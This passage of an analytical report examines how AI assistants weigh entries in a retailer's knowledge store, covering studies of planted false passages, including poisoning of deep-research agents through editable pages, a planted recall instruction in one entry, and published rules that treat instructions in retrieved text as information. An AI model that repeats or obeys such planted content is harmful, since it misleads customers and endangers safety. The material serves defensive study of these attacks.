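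A standard system, which searches once and then answers, gave the planted answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the planting. The figure was 24.4% for a system that let the model run small programs to sort through a much larger collection of text on the topic. The two systems were about equally accurate when nobody had planted anything. Part of the improvement may have come from the model seeing more correct passages rather than judging passages better, but an operator would benefit either way.

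In another of the four systems, separate copies of the model each read one document and then debated the answer. This system seemed to detect contradictions more often than the others but couldn't resolve them reliably. It failed to answer 41.4% of the questions even with no planted passage. Korn rebuilt the system from other researchers' work with some changes, so the original might do better.

Running more searches doesn't always bring in more sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across related questions, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone could edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. In simulated tests, a short addition to one of these pages led the agents to mention an invented product or business in 38% to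 51% of the reports for which the search had returned the altered text. Excluding all such pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

These researchers also note that most work on planted passages assumes the attacker can write to the store, which is often unrealistic when the store is curated. For the retailer, this makes the results more relevant to its own staff. The experiments show what happens once a false passage is in the store, however it got there, so an employee with permission to write to it could have the same effect as an attacker.

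### Benchmarks that disagree about the right answer

Some benchmarks reward models for sticking to the text they receive. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, gives a model a long document and a request, and checks whether the document supports the reply. FaithEval, published by Ming and colleagues in 2025, includes documents that contradict common knowledge, and a model scores a point on these by giving the document's answer.

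Other researchers count the same behavior as a mistake. Luo and colleagues used questions from FaithEval but listed the document's answer as the incorrect one, so a reply that would earn a point on FaithEval counted against the model. The models followed the FaithEval documents less often than any other material in the study, probably because the documents' claims were so obviously false.

In the HealthContradict tests, Zhang and colleagues told models to answer health questions from a document and marked them wrong if they repeated a false claim in it. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 80.2% to 42.3% with an incorrect document. Both models are old, and some of their errors came from following instructions, since a model that did exactly what the prompt asked would have been marked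 wrong whenever the document was incorrect.

Each way of scoring makes sense for some uses. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, including the parts that seem unwise. An assistant should also follow the store on the retailer's refund period, because what the model learned in training about typical refund periods is irrelevant. But a customer with a bottle of bleach wants to know what is safe. A company that chose its model by FaithEval's score on false documents could pick the one most likely to repeat entry (c).

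A better test would reward a model for answering the question the user meant and for pointing out any conflict. Luo and colleagues moved in this direction by scoring whether a reply flagged the false claim, corrected it and made clear what came from the document. *ConflictScore* measures how models handle documents that disagree, but it treats every document as equally reliable. It does not distinguish a dispute among good sources from one between a good source and a conspiracy website.

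### What nobody has varied

None of these studies varied only whether an entry's author had permission to write it. Shapira and colleagues varied who made a claim, how accurate that source had been and whether the claim came through a tool. Schuster and colleagues varied the type of source and its popularity. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) gave medical models identical text under labels that differed in expertise, such as a senior radiologist's note and a medical student's note. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varied signs of authority and conflicts of interest, and *AuthorityBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognize authoritative websites and people. These results don't show whether a model would treat "authorized" much as it treats "expert" or "government", or ignore the word.

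The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give a model the retailer's bleach entry with a note saying either that the author had write access or that the author did not, keeping the author's name, job and record of accuracy the same. If the model became much more confident in the chemistry when told the author had access, it would be treating permission as expertise. A second version could state how the operator had chosen its writers, to see whether the model gives permission more weight when the operator had tested their knowledge.

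The entries should also include declared facts, such as the refund period, to test whether models distinguish the power to set a policy from permission to edit the page that states it. No experiment described here tests that either.

The existing results also may not describe the best current models well. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are the most recent models in these studies, and newer ones are already in use. The tests on them used multiple-choice questions with invented claims, not a knowledge store that a company actually uses. An operator could learn more about its own assistant by adding a few harmless false entries to a test copy of its store and seeing which ones the assistant repeats.

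## Rules for weighing stored content

Some models repeat false entries by default but mostly stop when the prompt tells them to use their own knowledge. How much an assistant defers to its knowledge store therefore depends partly on the rules its developer and operator give it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules for their models. These cover in detail whose instructions a model should obey, but give much less guidance about which stored claims it should believe.

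### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions (the operator's, in the retailer's case), the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override. Text from tools, files and quotations has no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in it as information. A user can delegate authority to such text, for example by asking a coding assistant to build a feature in a project whose files explain how to do it.

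Entry (d), the instruction about a rival's recall, reaches the retailer's assistant as a search result, so under these rules the assistant has no duty to follow it. If the retailer moved the entry to the system prompt, it would become a developer's instruction, but this would not make a recall more likely.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organized around five values, on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision up to November 24. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and finds the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The main addition relevant to knowledge stores is a section on using context, which covers memories, past conversations, files and tool outputs.

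According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the change, a model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that the audience is wrong. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the two versions, notes that the model must also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. An agent that applied this rule to its notes would not record that a disk had failed when an engineer had only asked about it.

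In two of OpenAI's examples, stored information leads the model to ask a question. In one, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. In the other, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception, and counts both a flat refusal and simply placing the order as mistakes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help much with difficult cases. That complaint seems to apply to the bill example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. A plausible outage report with no suspicious details would have been a harder case.

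In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI did tell models to make sure their factual claims were correct, and to look further, hedge or decline when they weren't confident. Models were to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. On this ranking, saying nothing about the cleaning product would be better than repeating entry (c) with a caveat. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

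The ranking of instructions does not determine how much a stored entry should count as evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a framework for deciding "which instructions should apply in a given situation". A claim that a disk failed is not an instruction, so the ranking does not apply to it.

The 2025 version came closest to ranking sources when it discussed instructions in files. OpenAI thought a guidance file in the current project was likely to be more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder, and said a model shouldn't trust a random web page at all. Presumably the difference is who could have put the text there. If so, OpenAI was inferring trust from write access, but only to judge which instructions the user would want the model to follow. Another example shows that location isn't enough. A user asks the assistant to follow the security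 procedures on the company's internal wiki, and the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication. OpenAI wanted the assistant to notice that this contradicts normal security practice and to ask before acting.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has the same basic rule that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than as orders. Anthropic asks Claude to judge how far to trust such material and does not rank the sources. Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast between the two documents as a whole, describing OpenAI's as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. Anthropic also asks Claude to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security, and notes that channels only Claude can write to are usually more secure than those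 other people can write to. That is good advice about tampering, but it doesn't help with honest mistakes, such as a note Claude wrote after misreading an email.

Both documents therefore leave much for operators to decide. They also describe the companies' goals. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

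### Three policies an operator could choose

An operator could tell its assistant to defer to the store, to treat every entry as unverified, or to weigh each entry on its merits.

The case for deferring starts with the operator's right to limit an assistant to the operator's own documents. A retailer has to answer for what its assistant tells customers, as Air Canada did, and may not want a model guessing its terms from what other shops do. If an answer is wrong, staff can correct it for everyone by changing one entry. Trained knowledge also goes out of date, and it never included the retailer's outage.

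OpenAI gave an example of this in 2025. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes from a web search and gives an estimate of about 6.97 million, with its source and date. The rejected answer gives a 2022 census figure of about 6.11 million from memory. Searching was sensible, although an estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth than a slightly older count.

Deferring is also practical because models can do it. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer using only a document, all five gave the document's answer every time.

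A rule to answer only from the documents limits the assistant's sources but doesn't require it to assert every sentence in them. If the assistant suspects that an entry is false, it can still follow the rule by saying it can't answer.

Treating every entry as unverified makes sense when the assistant knows nothing about the writers. Under this policy, a writer can't gain the assistant's trust by adding "approved by the safety team" to an entry, and the operator doesn't have to estimate how reliable its staff are. The policy suits a journalist or lawyer who searches material that anyone could have written and intends to check every source anyway.

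The argument for weighing entries is that they differ in ways that bear on their truth. A weighing assistant would consider four things:

1. **The class of content.** For a declared fact, such as a refund period, did someone with the power to decide it do so, and is the decision still in force?
2. **The writer.** For other claims, how would the writer know, and how often have they been right about this kind of thing?
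3. **Plausibility.** Does the claim fit what the model learned in training and what independent entries report?
4. **The cost of error.** What happens if someone acts on the entry and it is false?

The cost of error doesn't affect how likely an entry is to be true, but it does affect how sure the assistant should be before stating the entry as fact. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is true, *B* the benefit to the user of a correct answer, and *H* the harm from a wrong one, both compared with giving no answer. Stating the entry gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile only if

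*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose the assistant thinks it 94% likely that a disk caused the outage, as in the earlier calculation. An engineer who wants a line for a monthly summary might lose five times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. The confidence needed to answer is then 5/6, or 83%, so the assistant can answer. If the engineer is about to replace every disk of that model, the ratio might be 50 to 1, which raises the threshold to 98%, and the assistant should suggest checking first. For the cleaning product, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require 99.99% confidence, but entry (c) raised the probability to only about 1.4%.

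These ratios are invented, and an assistant wouldn't need to calculate them. They show why it can reasonably give two people different answers based on the same entry.

### The retailer's entries under each policy

The table gives a sample reply for each entry under each policy. It assumes that the weighing assistant can see who is responsible for an entry and when they last checked it.

| Question | Defer to the store | Treat as unverified | Weigh the entry |
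|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A customer asks how long they have to get a refund | "You have 30 days." | "An unverified entry gives 30 days. Please confirm this with our staff." | "You have 30 days, under our current refund policy." |
| (b) An engineer asks what caused last March's outage | "A disk failure." | "An unverified entry blames a disk failure. I can't confirm it." | "The incident report of March 14 gives a disk failure as the cause. It doesn't include the disk's logs, so check with the infrastructure team before replacing anything." |
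| (c) A customer asks whether the cleaning product is safe to mix with bleach | "Yes, it's safe." | "An unverified entry lists it as safe to mix." | "No, don't mix them. Mixing bleach with other cleaners can release toxic gas. If you already have, get to fresh air, and call for emergency help if you have trouble breathing." |
| (d) A customer asks whether the rival's product is under recall | "Yes, it's under recall." | "An unverified entry mentions a recall." | "I can't confirm a recall. The manufacturer or the product safety regulator can tell you." |

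The deferring assistant handles entry (a) well. It believes the period is 30 days, says so, and accepts a return on day 25. The weighing assistant does the same once it has confirmed that the page records a decision by whoever sets refund terms.

The assistant that treats everything as unverified sends the customer to an employee, who will probably look at the same page. If it also refuses to process the refund until someone confirms the policy, the retailer gains very little from having an assistant.

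If the weighing assistant also found a January notice that set the period at 14 days, it would have to mention the conflict. It could say, "Our refund page gives 30 days, but a notice from January gives 14. I've asked the returns team which one applies." If the notice clearly replaced the page, it could answer 14 days.

With entry (b), the policies differ mainly in how they present the claim. The deferring assistant states a finding as though it had seen the disk, and might order replacements. The unverified reply is accurate but doesn't help the engineer decide whether to rely on the report. The weighing assistant treats the report as probably right. It files the outage under hardware faults, because that is easy to reverse, but doesn't order new disks. It also gives the report's date and says what evidence is missing, so the engineer knows what to check.

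Deferring fails most clearly on entry (c). The assistant believes the entry, tells the customer that the mixture is safe, and might suggest buying the two products together. A reply that calls the claim "unverified" is hardly better, because that word gives the customer no particular reason to expect toxic gas.

The weighing assistant thinks the entry is almost certainly false and doesn't repeat it to the customer. If an employee asks what the entry contains, the assistant can quote it and warn that it appears to be dangerously wrong. The employee needs to see the text to correct it.

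The assistant could be wrong, perhaps because the manufacturer has changed the formula since the model's training and the new product is safe to mix. In that case, the customer loses almost nothing by keeping the two apart, and the retailer can attach the new safety data sheet to the entry. An assistant that saw test results for the current formula should reconsider.

The retailer might also have told the assistant to answer only from the retailer's documents. The assistant should still warn the customer, because an operator's interest in controlling its assistant's sources doesn't justify letting someone poison themselves. In 2025, OpenAI promised people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products and encouraged, but did not require, other companies to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision did not change the set of principles containing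 this promise.

Entry (d) shows why ranking instructions isn't enough. A deferring assistant that followed the Model Spec wouldn't volunteer the recall to customers, because the order came from a search result. But it would still believe the recall had happened and would repeat the claim to anyone who asked. The weighing assistant puts the probability at about 23%, or about 4% if it suspects people have a motive to make this claim up. It doesn't carry out the instruction, but it tells the customer where to check, because even a 4% chance of a real recall may matter to someone who owns the product. If it can search the regulator's list itself, it should do that and give the result.

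The retailer might put the order in the system prompt, which would give it a developer's authority. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that a model should comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", although using its output to mislead people might break the company's usage policies. Its example was a chatbot that conceals which model it runs on. An invented recall could do much more harm to customers and the rival, and an assistant that weighs content would refuse to announce it without evidence.

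### Naming sources and asking owners

Naming a source helps most when the reader can use the name to check it. An engineer who reads "According to the incident report of March 14" can find the report and notice that nobody has updated it since, but can do little with "According to our records." In 2025, OpenAI suggested phrases such as "if my sources are correct" and "if my information is up to date," which are also vague because they don't name a specific source. A customer asking about the refund period needs only the answer and perhaps a link to the policy.

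The date on a stored page can mislead if it shows only when software copied the page. The useful date for a policy is when it took effect, and for an outage report it is when someone last examined the evidence.

When a conflict matters, the assistant should also tell the person responsible for the entry. For entry (c), it could send this message:

"The entry lists mixing this cleaning product with bleach as safe, which conflicts with standard safety advice, and it cites no data sheet. Could you check the manufacturer's data sheet or ask the chemist? Until you reply, I'm telling customers not to mix them."

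The message should go to whoever is responsible for safety pages as well as the writer, because the temporary worker may still believe the label was clear. Someone who planted a false recall would be even less help in checking it.

The assistant shouldn't correct the entry unless the retailer has authorized it to. If it rewrote every entry it doubted, its own mistakes would become the company's records, and the next assistant would find nothing that conflicted with them. The retailer should also decide in advance which messages the assistant may send. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the 2026 Model Spec, a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than their request implied. Hundreds of messages about stale opening hours would be a burden, though one message about bleach hardly is.

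### Choosing between memory and documents

Weighing stored content works only if a model can tell when a document should override what it already knows. In *TrustMargin*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make that choice without retraining the model. The model answers a question twice, once from memory and once with 20 Wikipedia passages, and the system then picks one of the two answers.

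To choose, TrustMargin measures how probable the model finds the words of each answer, using the average logarithm of the probability per token. It computes two numbers:

- The **prior margin** is the score of the document-based answer minus the score of the answer from memory when the model sees only the question. It is usually negative, because the model chose the answer from memory in that situation.
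- The **binding margin** compares how much each answer gains when the model sees the question as well as the passages. A positive number means that the document-based answer gains more. This keeps an answer from winning just because the passages mention it a lot.

The system adds half the binding margin to the prior margin and uses the document-based answer if the total is above −1.5. For example, if the prior margin is −2 and the binding margin is 1.4, the total is −1.3 and the system uses the document-based answer. If the binding margin is only 0.6, the total is −1.7 and the model keeps its answer from memory.

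Xu and colleagues tested this with three small Llama models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They scored answers out of 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. TrustMargin scored higher in every case than always using memory or always using the passages. For the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, passages raised the score on one set from 31.0 to 34.3 and lowered it on the other from 43.5 to 38.3. Averaged over both sets, that model scored 37.3 from memory, 36.3 with passages and 42.6 with TrustMargin. FLARE and DTR-RAG, two methods that decide when to search, each scored about 37.7.

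That is a real improvement, but even with TrustMargin the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones only 34.4% of the time, and it can't help when both answers are wrong. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones, so the scores don't show how well a modern assistant would do.

TrustMargin would probably reject the bleach entry if the model were confident enough about the chemistry. But if the retailer changed its refund period to 14 days and the model was confident it was 30, that confidence would count against the correct page. With the outage, the model's answer from memory would be a guess, so TrustMargin would probably accept a fluent report whether or not it was accurate. TrustMargin doesn't consider who decided a policy or how a writer knows about an event, so an assistant would still need the other parts of the weighing policy. The method also requires access to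 the model's probabilities, which companies that rent a model don't always get.

Shapira and colleagues found that stronger models can use some of this missing information, such as a source's past accuracy. But models that are harder to mislead can also be harder to correct, so making a model generally more skeptical is different from teaching it which entries to doubt.

### Objections to weighing

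Models still judge reliability poorly in some ways, such as giving extra weight to repeated text, so it would be unwise to give a model the four considerations and assume it will apply them well.

But software can do some of this work before passages reach the model. It can label refund terms as policies, remove duplicates, and hold back any claim that a chemical mixture is safe until someone attaches a data sheet. This last rule would catch entry (c) whichever model the retailer uses. It would also sometimes hold back true entries, so a rule this blunt makes sense only for subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

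Employees also need predictable answers. If a cashier hears "30 days" on Monday and "I'm not certain" on Tuesday, the assistant is of little use at the till. Fixed labels help here too, because every conversation then starts from the same classification of the entry. The retailer can also rerun a list of common questions whenever it changes models. These measures won't remove all the variation. For contract terms or official notices, where the exact wording matters, deferring to the approved text is the better policy. A retailer can do that for one part of its knowledge store and have the assistant weigh entries in the rest.

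Too many warnings may also lead people to stop reading them. Under the earlier figures, about 94% of authorized entries on ordinary questions were right, so an assistant that attached a warning to each would usually be warning about a correct entry. Employees would soon learn to skip the warnings, and would presumably miss those on wrong entries too. A weighing assistant can avoid much of this by following OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. For example, the refund answer needs no warning, but the outage answer does if the engineer is about to buy disks.

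The objection about persuasion is harder to answer. If an assistant can question stored entries, a user may persuade it to reject a true one, since some models readily adopt users' suggestions. For example, a customer who wanted a late refund could insist that the refund period was 60 days.

The assistant should check whether the customer has offered evidence or only insisted. For a declared fact, the relevant evidence is a record of the decision, and a customer's wish for a refund isn't one. If the customer says that a manager promised 60 days, the assistant can tell the returns team while continuing to give the published policy. It will occasionally repeat an outdated page this way, but the team can correct that later.

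An assistant should require less evidence to act on a report of danger than on a report of safety. If a customer reports choking fumes from a mixture of products, the assistant should stop describing the mixture as safe, even before anyone has confirmed the report. But it should keep an existing warning even if a customer says they have mixed the products for years without trouble. Someone could exploit this caution by inventing complaints about a harmless product, so the retailer would need to investigate complaints promptly and lift baseless warnings.

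### What the store has to supply

A weighing assistant can't consider details it never receives. In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers give a model enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is. A search tool, however, may return a sound policy and a careless safety claim in the same batch, so the retailer would need to supply information about each entry:

| Information | Example | How the assistant would use it |
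|---|---|---|
| Class of content | Refund policy, outage report or chemical safety claim | To know what kind of support the entry needs |
| Decision behind a policy | Approved by the director who sets refund terms, effective January 5 | To tell an actual policy from an edit to the page |
| Writer's role and basis | Engineer who replaced the disk | To judge how the writer could know |
| Evidence | Link to disk logs or a safety data sheet | To check the claim or show that nobody has supported it |
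| Dates | Written March 14, last checked March 20 | To notice that an entry may be out of date |
| Origin | Copied from another entry | To avoid counting one source twice |
| Status and owner | Approved, infrastructure team | To exclude drafts and send questions to the right people |

If the retailer has checked enough of a writer's entries, it could also supply the writer's accuracy on that kind of claim, rather than one score for all subjects.

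The software should fill in these details from the company's own records wherever it can, and keep them separate from the text of the entry. Otherwise, a writer could type "approved by the director" into the entry, and the model might take that for an approval. OpenAI gave similar advice about instructions in 2025, recommending that developers put untrusted text in marked blocks so that a model can tell it apart from their own words. If a document is split into chunks, each chunk needs its own copy of the details.

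Some of these labels will still be wrong, because an employee may choose the wrong class for an entry or tick "last checked" without checking anything. Passing along employees' names could also reveal those names to customers, so a job title will often be better, with the name available to staff who need to investigate.

An "authorized" label would add little here, since the retailer would have to put it on all four entries. A note on how the retailer chose the writers would be more useful, for example "only staff who have passed the chemical safety course may edit".
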